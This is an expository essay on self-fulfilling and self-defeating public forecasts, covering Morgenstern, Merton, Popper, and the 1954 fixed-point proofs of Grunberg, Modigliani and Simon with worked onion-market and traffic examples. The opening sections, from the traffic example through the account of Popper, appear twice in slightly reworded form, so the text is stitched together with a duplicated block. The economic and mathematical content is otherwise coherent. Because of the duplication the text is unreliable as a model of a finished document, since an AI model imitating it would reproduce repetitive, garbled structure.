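# Can a published forecast be correct once people react to it? The fixed-point results of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon

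## Why was it thought that announcing a forecast must spoil it?

Unlike planets, people can hear forecasts about themselves and act on them. Suppose a traffic service works out that 20 of every 100 drivers going home this evening will take the river road, leaving it nearly empty. If the service keeps this to itself, 20 drivers take the road and the forecast is right. If the service announces it, drivers who would have queued elsewhere switch to the river road, so 80 take it and the forecast is wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of predictions that influence what they predict, gives traffic forecasts as an example of a prediction that can make itself wrong.

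From the 1920s on, several economists and philosophers worried, reasonably, that cases like this one showed a general problem. If publishing a forecast changes the behaviour it predicts, then perhaps no published forecast of a social event can be right except by luck. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, replied with proofs that a correct published forecast can exist.

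Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished between private and public forecasts. A *private forecast* is one that nobody announces, so it cannot change what it is about. A *public forecast* is one that the forecaster announces to the people whose behaviour it concerns. Call the public forecast P. The *reaction function* R is the rule that gives the outcome, R(P), that follows when the forecaster publishes P. On the river road, the fewer drivers the service forecasts, the more turn up, and a simple rule with that property is R(P) = 100 − P. Publishing 20 brings 80 drivers; publishing 70 brings 30. (The 20 drivers who come when the service stays silent are not a value of R at all, since silence is not a forecast.)

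R depends on how many drivers hear the forecast, how many believe it, and what each of them expects the others to do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's market model the price that follows a forecast depends on how far suppliers believe it. So R can be different for a forecaster with a poor reputation than for a trusted one, even with the same public and the same facts.

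A *correct public forecast* is a P that equals the outcome it leads to, so that R(P) = P. Mathematicians call such a P a *fixed point* of R, because applying R leaves it unchanged. A *self-defeating forecast*, like the forecast of 20 drivers, would have been right if the forecaster had kept it private, but announcing it makes it wrong. A *self-fulfilling forecast* comes true because somebody announced it, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money and the bank fails.

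A forecast can be a fixed point without being self-fulfilling. Say a newspaper prints that the sun will rise tomorrow at 6.40, and it does. The sun would still have risen at 6.40 if the newspaper had printed 9.15. So R(P) is 6.40 for every P, and the forecast of 6.40 is a fixed point even though printing it had no effect on the sunrise. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives a general test for whether a belief is self-fulfilling, which is to ask what would have happened if the belief had been different. Suppose a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted, teaches him better, and the pupil does well. If the pupil would have done poorly under a teacher who thought him mediocre, the belief caused his success. If he would have done well regardless, the belief was accurate but did not cause his success, just as the forecast did not cause the sunrise.

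Biggs adds a further condition, that at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think their belief simply reflects reality. This rules out conventions like driving on the left in Britain, where every driver knows that he does it because the others do. The condition doesn't affect whether a forecast comes true, which depends only on whether R(P) equals P.

### The sceptical argument

With these terms the case against public forecasts goes as follows.

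1. People who hear a forecast and believe it take it into account when they decide what to do.
2. What they then do changes the outcome, so the outcome is no longer the one in the forecast.
3. The forecaster can allow for this reaction and publish a corrected forecast, but people react to the corrected forecast as well, and the outcome moves again.
4. Therefore no forecast that the forecaster publishes can be right.

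It is hard to deny that people react to forecasts if they hear them and have some reason to care. Their reaction changes the outcome only if enough of them respond. The argument depends mostly on the claim that the corrections never end, because otherwise the forecaster could redo the calculation with the reaction included. If the traffic service knows that announcing 20 drivers will bring 80, it could announce 80 instead. But drivers who hear 80 stay away, and 20 come. The service then has to correct its forecast again, which returns it to 20.

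### Who held which version

Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, went furthest. In his 1928 habilitation thesis, *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), he concluded that nobody could forecast the economy with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. Some of his objections, if they hold, undermine private forecasts as much as published ones. According to *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019), he rejected the curves the Harvard Economic Service used to look for regular patterns in business, because he thought an economy was too complex to have such patterns. He also thought economic data were too few and too unlike one another for statistical induction.

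Morgenstern's argument from publication is separate. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he held that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome, and that this necessarily invalidated the forecast. He thought the same of forecasts about the social world at large, which he contrasted with forecasts of natural events. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a weaker paraphrase, in which accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public ones *can* negate themselves. The river road example is enough to show that a forecast can defeat itself, but not that every forecast does.

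One of Morgenstern's examples was the chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Holmes can take the train all the way to Dover, but Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at a station on the way. Moriarty can foresee this, so Holmes should go on to Dover after all, but Moriarty can foresee that too, and so on without end. This has the same form as the endless correction of a published forecast, although it takes place in the heads of two people and involves no forecaster.

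*Morgenstern on the Methodology of Economic Forecasting* (1929), a long review in the *Journal of Political Economy*, described Morgenstern's book as one of the rare books that can force a field to change direction, provided that people take them seriously.

In a 1935 article, Morgenstern criticized equilibrium theories in economics that assume perfect foresight. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) translates passages in which he objects that such theories need demigods, all exactly alike, instead of ordinary people, and that each of them would have to master all of economic theory. This complaint differs from the one about publication, because someone can accept that a correct forecast exists and still doubt that any human being knows enough to work it out.

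Another Austrian economist, Ludwig von Mises, made a narrower claim, which applied only to warnings. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* he wrote that human expectations do not affect the course of nature, but a forecast about human affairs may prove wrong if it leads people to act successfully to avoid what it predicts. He added that people often consult soothsayers for this purpose.

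In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) began from a saying of his colleague W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton argued that public definitions of a situation, including predictions, become part of the situation and so affect what happens next. He thought this was peculiar to human affairs, and remarked that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. He used "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that is false at the outset and produces the behaviour that makes it true, so the term does not cover every forecast that comes true because it was announced. One of his examples is the belief that war between two nations is inevitable. Because they expect war, each side arms and reads the other's defensive moves as offensive ones, which helps to bring the war about. Merton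 discussed the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

Merton's examples are a problem for the sceptical argument. As in that argument, people hear a prediction and change what they do, but the change moves the outcome *towards* the prediction. A newspaper that declares war inevitable, and so helps to start one, has published a correct forecast, even if publishing it was a terrible thing to do. To conclude that no public forecast can be right, a sceptic has to assume that reactions always push the outcome away from the forecast, and there is no reason to accept this in general.

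According to Perdomo, Simon says at the start of his 1954 paper that he learned of the problem from a work published in 1944 by Friedrich Hayek, another economist from Vienna. Simon thus credits Hayek with raising the question, but this does not show that Hayek agreed with Morgenstern's answer.

The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", because in the legend the oracle's prophecy sets off the events that fulfil it. He discussed it in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appeared as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. Biggs treats this as a rediscovery of Merton's idea, but Popper's description is wider, since it also covers predictions that prevent the event. For a time Popper believed that the effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural ones. He later changed his mind, arguing that in biology too,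 even molecular biology, expectations often help to bring about what was expected. This change seems right to me as far as forecasting goes. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never managed to reconcile the effect with the rest of his philosophy of science.

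## Why was it thought that announcing a forecast must spoil it?

People, unlike planets, can hear a forecast about themselves and act on it. Suppose a traffic service predicts that 20 of every 100 drivers going home this evening will take the river road, leaving it nearly empty. If the service keeps this to itself, 20 drivers take the road and the forecast is right. If the service announces it, drivers who would have queued elsewhere switch to the river road, 80 of them turn up, and the forecast is wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of predictions that influence what they predict, give traffic forecasts as an example of a prediction that can make itself wrong.

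From the 1920s on, cases like this one led several economists and philosophers to worry that if publishing a forecast changes the behaviour it predicts, then perhaps no published forecast of a social event can be right except by luck. The worry is reasonable, but in 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, replied with proofs that a correct published forecast can exist.

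Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished between private and public forecasts. A *private forecast* is one that nobody announces, so it cannot change what it is about. A *public forecast* is one that the forecaster announces to the people whose behaviour it concerns. Call the public forecast P. The *reaction function* R is the rule that gives the outcome, R(P), that follows when the forecaster publishes P. On the river road, the fewer drivers the service forecasts, the more turn up, and a simple rule with that property is R(P) = 100 − P. Publishing 20 brings 80 drivers; publishing 70 brings 30. (The 20 drivers who come when the service stays silent are not a value of R at all, since silence is not a forecast.)

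R depends on how many drivers hear the forecast, how many believe it, and what each of them expects the others to do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's market model the price that follows a forecast depends on how far suppliers believe it. So R can be different for a forecaster with a poor reputation than for a trusted one, even with the same public and the same facts.

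A *correct public forecast* is a P that equals the outcome it leads to, so that R(P) = P. Mathematicians call such a P a *fixed point* of R, because R leaves it unchanged. A *self-defeating forecast* would have been right if the forecaster had kept it private, but announcing it makes it wrong, as with the forecast of 20 drivers. A *self-fulfilling forecast* comes true because somebody announced it, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

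A forecast can be a fixed point without being self-fulfilling, though the two ideas are easily confused. Suppose a newspaper prints that the sun will rise tomorrow at 6.40, and it does. The sun would still have risen at 6.40 if the newspaper had printed 9.15. So R(P) is 6.40 for every P, and 6.40 is a fixed point even though the forecast had no effect on the sunrise. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tests for self-fulfilment in general by asking what would have happened if the belief had been different. For example, a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted and teaches him better, and the pupil does well. The belief caused his success if he would have done poorly under a teacher who thought him mediocre, but not if he would have done well regardless.

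Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake their belief for a simple reflection of reality. This rules out conventions like driving on the left in Britain, where every driver knows he does it because the others do. The requirement makes no difference to whether a forecast comes true, since P is correct if R(P) equals P, whether or not the people involved understand why.

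### The sceptical argument

With these terms the case against public forecasts goes as follows.

1. People who hear a forecast and believe it take it into account when they decide what to do.
2. What they then do changes the outcome, so the outcome is no longer the one in the forecast.
3. The forecaster can allow for this reaction and publish a corrected forecast, but people react to the corrected forecast as well, and the outcome moves again.
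4. Therefore no forecast that the forecaster publishes can be right.

It is hard to deny that people react to a forecast if they hear it and have some reason to care. Their reaction changes the outcome only if enough of them respond. The argument depends mostly on the claim that the forecaster would have to keep correcting the forecast forever. Otherwise, the forecaster could simply recalculate with the reaction included. If the traffic service knows that announcing 20 drivers will bring 80, it could announce 80 instead. But drivers who hear 80 stay away, and only 20 come. If the service then corrects its forecast to 20, 80 drivers come again.

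### Who held which version

Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, took the most extreme position. In his 1928 habilitation thesis, *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), he concluded that nobody could forecast the economy using only economic theory and statistics. Some of his objections, if they hold, apply equally to forecasts that are never published. *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019) recounts that he rejected the curves in which the Harvard Economic Service looked for regular patterns, because he thought an economy was too complex for anyone to discern them. He also thought economic data were too few and too dissimilar for statistical induction.

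His argument from publication is separate. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account, Morgenstern held that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome, necessarily invalidating the forecast. He thought the same of forecasts about the social world at large, and contrasted them with forecasts of natural events. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, paraphrases him more softly, saying that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public ones *can* negate themselves. The river road example shows that a forecast can defeat itself, but it doesn't follow that every forecast will.

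One of Morgenstern's examples was the chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Holmes can take the train all the way to Dover, but Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at a station on the way. Moriarty can foresee this, so Holmes should go on to Dover after all, but Moriarty can foresee that too, and so on. No forecaster is involved, but the two men's reasoning about each other leads to the same kind of endless correction.

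*Morgenstern on the Methodology of Economic Forecasting* (1929), a review in the *Journal of Political Economy*, counted the book among the few that can force a field in a new direction if people take them seriously.

In a 1935 article, Morgenstern turned to economic equilibrium theories that assume perfect foresight. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) translates passages in which he objects that such theories require identical demigods rather than ordinary human beings, and that each of them would have to master economic theory. This objection differs from the one about publication, because someone can accept that a correct forecast exists and still doubt that any human being knows enough to work it out.

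Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, made a narrower claim. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* he wrote that human expectations do not affect the course of nature, but that a forecast about human affairs may turn out wrong if it leads people to act successfully to avoid what it predicts. He added that people often consult soothsayers because they want to avoid something bad. His argument applies to warnings and does not show that announcing other kinds of forecast must spoil them.

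The American sociologist Robert Merton concentrated on predictions that help to make themselves true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) begins with a saying of the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton argued that public definitions of a situation, including predictions, become part of the situation and so affect what happens next. He thought this happened only in human affairs, noting that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. His definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy was narrower than the one above, because the belief had to be false at the outset and then produce the behaviour that made it true. One of his examples is the belief that war between two nations is inevitable. Each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow, and the expectation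 helps to bring the war about. He discussed the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

Merton's examples weaken the sceptical argument. In them, as in the argument, people hear a prediction and change what they do, but the change moves the outcome towards the prediction. If a newspaper declares war inevitable and so helps to start one, its forecast was correct, though publishing it may have been a terrible thing to do. To conclude that no public forecast can be right, a sceptic must assume that reactions never make the outcome match the forecast, and Merton's examples are a reason to doubt that assumption.

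According to Perdomo, Simon says at the start of his 1954 paper that he learned of the problem from a 1944 work by Friedrich Hayek, another economist from Vienna. Simon credits Hayek only with raising the question, so the remark does not show that Hayek agreed with Morgenstern's answer.

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as articles in 1944 and 1945 and later as a book, the philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", because the oracle in the legend plays a leading part in fulfilling its own prophecy. Biggs treats this as a rediscovery or renaming of Merton's idea, but Popper's description is broader because it also covers predictions that prevent an event. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that admitting the effect in the human sciences led Popper into inconsistencies that he never resolved. For a time he believed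 that the effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural ones. He later abandoned this view, arguing that expectations often help to bring about what was expected in biology too, even in molecular biology. If he was right, Morgenstern and Merton drew the line between nature and society in slightly the wrong place, since a forecast can go wrong in this way wherever something that affects the outcome also responds to the forecast.

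### Two problems, and a gap

Merton's problem was about testing theories, while Morgenstern's was whether a forecaster who has to publish can be right at all. Merton complained that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" that he was right all along. The bank in his story was sound until the rumour started, and its failure proves nothing about its earlier condition. Palacio-Vera adds that people's expectations can make a correct prediction fail its test, as well as make a false one pass.

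The two problems have different remedies. An economist who only wants to test a theory can seal the forecast in an envelope and open it after the event. Medical researchers do something similar. Biggs describes experiments in which doctors give a painkiller openly to some patients and secretly, through a drip, to others. The difference between the groups shows how much of the relief came from belief. Secrecy doesn't help a central bank or a traffic service, because their forecasts are useful only once people hear them.

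Even a correct public forecast doesn't show that the theory behind it is true if publishing the forecast affects the outcome. A forecaster might wrongly believe that half of all drivers prefer the river road no matter what, and so publish a forecast of 50. By the rule R(P) = 100 − P, 50 drivers come, and 50 will come every evening that he repeats the forecast. His forecast is right each time, but his theory is still false, because only 20 would have come if he had published nothing.

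That forecast of 50 also exposes the gap in the sceptical argument. If the service publishes 20, it gets 80, and if it then publishes 80, it gets 20. The sceptic is right that it can go on correcting itself this way for years and miss by 60 drivers every evening. But these corrections show only that R(P) differs from P for the forecasts the service tried, 20 and 80. The sceptic's conclusion requires R(P) to differ from P for every forecast the service could publish, and the two are equal at 50.

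The rule 100 − P is a convenient choice, but one example is enough to refute the claim that announcing a forecast *must* spoil it. It does not show that a correct public forecast always exists. Suppose a newspaper has to say whether Holmes will leave the train at Dover or at an earlier station, and both he and Moriarty read it. Moriarty waits at whichever station it names, so Holmes gets off at the other. R swaps the two stations and leaves neither in place, so Morgenstern's conclusion holds in this case. The river road has a correct forecast because the number of drivers can fall anywhere between the extremes, while Holmes cannot get off between his two stations. Whether any forecast can still be correct once it is announced therefore depends on the shape of R, which cannot be determined just from knowing that people react and that their reactions change the outcome.

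## How did Grunberg and Modigliani prove that a correct public forecast can exist?

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) gave two conditions on the reaction function R that together guarantee a correct public forecast exists. R must be continuous, meaning roughly that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. It must also be bounded, meaning that the outcome stays between a fixed minimum and maximum whatever the forecaster publishes. Within those limits, people may react to the forecast as strongly as they like and in either direction.

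Palacio-Vera sets out the steps of their proof, which uses the market for an ordinary commodity. The forecaster starts with a theory of the market, in the form of simultaneous equations, and solves them for the price to get his private forecast. If he then publishes a forecast P, suppliers take it into account when they form their expectations, which in turn affect the price. The price is therefore a function of the published forecast, p = R(P), and it remains to show that R(P) = P for some P.

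### An onion market

In an invented onion market, growers have to plant months before they know the price. At price p, buyers want 100 − 2p tonnes. Growers bring 10 tonnes to market plus one tonne for every unit of price they expect, so if they expect a price of 24, they bring 34 tonnes.

This link between supply and the expected price is reasonable. Desgranges and Gauthier (2013) describe a corn market in which, one period before he observes the price, each farmer picks the quantity with the highest expected profit. Suppose that growing q tonnes of onions costs the growers q²/2 in all. One more tonne then costs about q, so each extra tonne costs more than the last. If no grower is big enough to move the price by himself, the growers add tonnes until the cost of one more equals the price they expect, which means q equals the expected price. The other 10 tonnes might come from farms with long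 contracts, which deliver the same amount every year.

Suppose growers expect a price of 24 if nobody publishes a forecast. They bring 34 tonnes, and the market clears when 100 − 2p = 34, so the price is 33. A forecaster who knows all this and does not publish should forecast 33.

Now suppose he publishes a forecast P and every grower believes it. Growers expect P, so they bring 10 + P tonnes, and the market clears when

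100 − 2p = 10 + P, which gives p = 45 − 0.5P.

If he publishes 33, growers bring 43 tonnes and the price is 28.5, so the forecast is self-defeating and misses by 4.5. To find a correct public forecast, he sets the price equal to the forecast, P = 45 − 0.5P, and gets P = 30. If he publishes 30, growers bring 40 tonnes. Buyers want 100 − 60 = 40 tonnes at a price of 30, so the price is 30, as forecast.

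Growers react to this forecast, as the sceptic says they will, and the price moves from 33 to 30, the price in the forecast.

The price of 30 is also the one an introductory textbook would give for this market. If growers could see the price before deciding how much to sell, they would bring 10 + p tonnes, and supply would equal demand at p = 30. Palacio-Vera points out that in the standard analysis, expectations may affect how a market reaches this price, but not the price itself. In Grunberg and Modigliani's market, expectations affect the equilibrium price itself. Onion growers who wrongly expect a price of 24 plant too little and find out too late to plant more, so the price that season is 33.

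### The proof for one price

In the onion example, R is a straight line, so school algebra is enough to solve it. The proof also has to cover curved reaction functions, including ones too complicated to solve. For a single price, it needs only the *intermediate value theorem*. Under this theorem, a continuous function that is positive at one end of an interval and negative at the other equals zero somewhere in between.

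Let L be the lowest price the market could reach and H the highest. Whatever forecast between L and H the forecaster publishes, the price that follows also lies between L and H. Define the gap

g(P) = R(P) − P,

which is how far the price turns out to be above the forecast. The proof then goes as follows.

1. If the forecaster publishes L, the price cannot be any lower than L, so g(L) is zero or positive.
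2. If he publishes H, the price cannot be any higher than H, so g(H) is zero or negative.
3. Since R is continuous, so is g.
4. If g is zero at L or at H, that forecast is correct. Otherwise g is positive at L and negative at H, so by the intermediate value theorem it is zero at some P between them. At that P, R(P) = P.

In the onion market nobody buys at a price above 50, so we can take L = 0 and H = 50. A forecast of 0 produces a price of 45, so the gap is 45. A forecast of 50 produces a price of 20, so the gap is −30. As the forecast rises from 0 to 50, the gap falls steadily, reaching zero when the forecast is 30.

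If R is continuous, people's reactions can't push the price away from every possible forecast. When the forecast is as low as possible, the price can miss it only by being higher, and when the forecast is as high as possible, the price can miss it only by being lower. The difference between the price and the forecast changes continuously between these extremes, so it must be zero for at least one forecast, and that forecast is correct.

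The proof also needs R to be bounded. Suppose that bidders at an auction always pay exactly 1 more than the catalogue estimate, so that R(P) = P + 1. This R is continuous, but every estimate is too low by 1. The proof fails because R(P) rises without limit. Real bidders have limited money, so they cannot keep paying more than the estimate as it rises. With that limit, the proof works again.

The proof guarantees at least one correct forecast, but it doesn't rule out several. The onion market has exactly one because a higher forecast always leads to a lower price, so the gap falls as the forecast rises and crosses zero only once. The proof also doesn't identify the correct forecast. Perdomo complains that both 1954 papers established that a correct forecast exists without explaining how a forecaster could efficiently find it. Grunberg later put the result cautiously, writing in *Predictability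 and Reflexivity* (1986) that for most self-defeating forecasts of social events at least one correct public forecast exists "conceptually".

### Several prices at once

A forecaster often has to publish more than one number, and the numbers can interfere with each other. Suppose he forecasts the price of wheat, W, and the price of barley, B, to farmers who can grow either. If he forecasts a high price for barley, farmers plant barley on land they would have used for wheat, so wheat becomes scarcer and dearer. Say the prices that follow are

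wheat: 40 − 0.5W + 0.25B

barley: 22.5 − 0.5B + 0.25W.

If he publishes 31 for wheat and 26 for barley, wheat sells at 31 but barley sells at 17.25. If he keeps the wheat forecast and lowers the barley forecast to about 20.2, the barley forecast is correct. But farmers then plant less barley and more wheat, so wheat sells at about 29.5 instead of 31. If he publishes 30 for wheat and 20 for barley, both forecasts are correct.

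These equations are again simple enough to solve directly, but for curved ones the intermediate value theorem is no longer enough. With one price, the gap between outcome and forecast is a single number, which must pass through zero to change from positive to negative. With two prices, the gap is an arrow in a plane, which can turn from pointing up to pointing down by swinging sideways, without its length reaching zero. So even if the arrow points in opposite directions for forecasts at opposite extremes, that does not prove that the gap is zero for any forecast.

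Grunberg and Modigliani therefore used a theorem that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had proved early in the twentieth century. *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem* covers any number of variables:

> If a set of points is closed, bounded, convex and not empty, then every continuous function from the set to itself has a fixed point.

A set is *closed* if it includes its own edges, and *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The pairs of prices with wheat between 0 and 60 and barley between 0 and 40 form a rectangle, which meets all the conditions, and for any forecast in the rectangle, the two equations above give prices that are also in it. With a hundred prices, the rectangle becomes a hundred-dimensional box, and the theorem still applies. With one price, it becomes the interval from L to H, and the theorem gives the same result as the intermediate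 value theorem did.

The convexity condition is easy to overlook because prices and percentages nearly always satisfy it, but times of day don't. For example, the owner of a café that never closes might publish a forecast of the busiest time in the next 24 hours. Suppose the regulars dislike crowds, so they all come an hour later than the published time. If the forecast is 3 p.m., they come at 4 p.m., and if it is 11.30 p.m., they come at 12.30 a.m. A small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome, and the outcome is always a time of day, yet every forecast is wrong by an hour. The proof for one price fails here because times of day form a circle, which has no lowest and highest points between which the error would have to change direction.

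Brouwer's theorem is fairly easy to picture for two variables. We can reshape the rectangle into a disc. If R moved every point in the disc, so that no forecast was correct, we could draw a straight line from each outcome R(P) through the forecast P to the rim. This would send every forecast P to a point on the rim. Nearby points would go to nearby points, because R is continuous, and points already on the rim would stay where they were. The whole disc would then be squashed onto its rim without tearing and without moving the rim, like a drumskin pushed entirely onto its hoop in one piece. This is impossible, though proving it takes some topology, so R must leave at least one point where it is.

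Simon used the same theorem in 1954 to study how polls affect elections. The three men had been colleagues. Grunberg (1953), in *Notes on Historical Events and General Laws*, gave his affiliation as the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Modigliani was there from 1952 to 1960, and in *An Interview with Franco Modigliani*, by Barnett and Solow (2000), he named Simon as one of the two people who led the group. In *Herbert Simon*, an autobiographical piece for the Nobel Prize website, Simon recalls that he and Modigliani had also gone to the staff seminars of the Cowles Commission, a centre for mathematical economics in Chicago. They evidently had many chances to talk about forecasting, but this doesn't settle who first thought of using the theorem.

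### When growers only half believe the forecaster

So far every onion grower has believed the forecast completely. Suppose instead that growers treat it with some suspicion and move only halfway from the 24 they would have expected to the figure P that the forecaster publishes. They then expect 12 + 0.5P and bring 22 + 0.5P tonnes, so the price is

p = 39 − 0.25P.

This equals P at 31.2, so the correct public forecast is now 31.2 instead of 30. Nothing else about the market has changed. Buyers want as many onions as before at each price, and growers have the same costs.

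More generally, let w be the fraction of the way that growers move towards the forecast, so that w is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they believe it fully. The price is then

p = 33 − 0.5w(P − 24).

The 33 is the price that would result if the forecaster published nothing, and the other term is the effect of publishing. That effect is larger the more growers believe him and the further his forecast is from the 24 they already expected.

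| How far growers move towards the forecast (w) | Price that follows forecast P | Correct public forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 33 |
| 1/4 | 36 − 0.125P | 32 |
| 1/2 | 39 − 0.25P | 31.2 |
| 3/4 | 42 − 0.375P | about 30.5 |
| 1 | 45 − 0.5P | 30 |

If nobody believes the forecaster, he can publish his private forecast of 33 and it will be right. The more people believe him, the further his published forecast has to be from 33.

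A fixed point exists in every row, so the theorem still holds when growers only partly believe the forecast. But the forecaster has to know how much they believe him to choose the right number. If he publishes 30 on the assumption that growers believe him fully, and they move their expectations only halfway to it, the price is 31.5. If he publishes 31.2 on the assumption that they move halfway, and they believe him fully, the price is 29.4. Both errors are smaller than the 4.5 he would have missed by if he had published his private forecast to growers who believed it, so even a rough idea of his credibility helps. The errors would be larger in a market where supply responded more strongly to the expected price.

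He could try to learn his credibility from experience. Suppose he published 30 last year and the price was 31.5. The price would have been 33 if he had published nothing and 30 if growers had fully believed him, so they must have responded half as much as they would have with full belief. This works only if he knows everything else about the market and nothing has changed since. His reputation may well have changed, since last year's forecast was wrong.

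The forecaster doesn't always need to know what each grower believes. In the onion market, total supply depends only on the average expectation, so the correct forecast is 31.2 whether every grower moves halfway to the forecast or half of them believe it completely and the other half ignore it. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, similarly argues that in a market with a fixed production lag, differences between firms' expectations have a negligible effect on the total as long as one firm's errors are not strongly correlated with those of the others. So it does little harm if some growers trust the forecaster too much and others too little, but it matters if growers in general distrust him. If the relation between supply and expected price were a curve rather than a straight line, the average would not be enough, and the forecaster would have to know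 how belief was spread among the growers.

How much growers believe a forecast can also depend on the forecast itself. Growers who expect 24 may take a forecast of 30 seriously but dismiss a forecast of 48. Then w changes with P, and R becomes a curve. A correct forecast still exists as long as w does not jump, but the forecaster has to know how much growers would believe each possible figure.

Palacio-Vera concludes that the information requirements are stringent, because a forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including the one for how far suppliers will believe him. The forecaster may therefore never discover the correct forecast, even though it exists. Palacio-Vera adds that this is hard to reconcile with a common argument for competitive markets, that they can allocate resources efficiently without a public authority gathering large amounts of information. The forecaster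 who publishes 30 in the onion market must first gather this kind of information.

The same knowledge would also let him mislead people. If growers believe him fully and he publishes 20, they bring only 30 tonnes and the price is 35. He can work this out in advance, so a forecaster with onions in storage would have a motive to publish 20. Palacio-Vera notes that a forecaster who knew exactly how far people believed him could publish a false forecast while keeping a correct one private.

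### Are the main difficulties those of private forecasting?

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties of forecasting social events "turn out to be those of private predictions". This fits their proof, which assumes that the forecaster has a complete theory of the market, including how suppliers form their expectations and how a published forecast would change them. A forecaster with such a theory already knows R, and by the theorem R has a fixed point if it is continuous and bounded. The hard part is getting the theory, which he would need even for a private forecast.

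Many good private forecasters have no such theory. Suppose the price of onions has been 33 for ten years, and a clerk at the ministry of agriculture forecasts 33 for next year because it has always been 33. His private forecast is as good as the economist's, but he knows nothing about how growers would react to an announcement. If the minister asks him for a forecast to publish, he cannot get from 33 to 30 or to 31.2. Publication is a separate and serious difficulty for him, so the conclusion holds only for forecasters who understand why the price is what it is.

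In one respect, a public forecast can require less knowledge than a private one. To forecast 33 privately, the economist has to know that growers expect 24. If he publishes the forecast and growers believe it completely, he doesn't need to know this, because they will replace their own expectation with his. This is why 24 does not appear in p = 45 − 0.5P. But if growers only partly believe him, he needs to know both what they would have expected and how far they will move toward his forecast.

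Palacio-Vera finds something similar in a model where a very large number of people each choose between two actions and revise their expectations when those expectations turn out to be wrong. Some are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. Others are "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Onion growers resemble the hermits, since each has a reason to plant less if he thinks the others will plant more.

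Palacio-Vera argues that Grunberg and Modigliani's results hold only if a significant proportion of people are hermits. The outcome then settles at a stable equilibrium, and a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people believe him. If everyone is a tracker, a forecaster whom everyone believes can publish a correct forecast even where no correct private forecast is possible. Each depositor acts on what he thinks the others will do, which may be impossible to find out, but if all the depositors believe an announcement, they all know what to expect. The main obstacle for a forecaster facing trackers is therefore his credibility rather than the difficulty of private forecasting.

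The forecaster also doesn't have to know how far growers trust him if they already expect the correct price. Suppose that, without a forecast, they expect 30 instead of 24, and the price is therefore 30. If he publishes 30, growers who believe him and growers who ignore him all expect 30. The public forecast is then the same as the private one, and it is correct for every value of w.

Muth proposed that markets generally work like this. In his hypothesis of *rational expectations*, firms' expectations tend to be about the same, on average, as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. One consequence he listed was that a "public prediction" in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would have no substantial effect unless the forecaster had inside information. He argued that if the theory predicted much better than the firms did, somebody could profit from it by storing goods to sell later,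 running a firm, or selling forecasts to the firms. This opportunity would disappear only when firms' expectations matched the theory's predictions. In the onion market, anyone who knew that growers expected 24 and would get 33 could make money by planting more, and as people did so the price would fall towards 30.

Under Muth's hypothesis, a correct public forecast is easy to make, mostly because it tells growers nothing they don't already know, which also makes it pointless. Muth also reported mixed results from studies of actual expectations. The average expectation in an industry was as accurate as elaborate systems of equations, but firms disagreed considerably with one another, and reported expectations generally underestimated how much things would change. These errors leave some room for a forecaster to be useful, so the problem of credibility can return.

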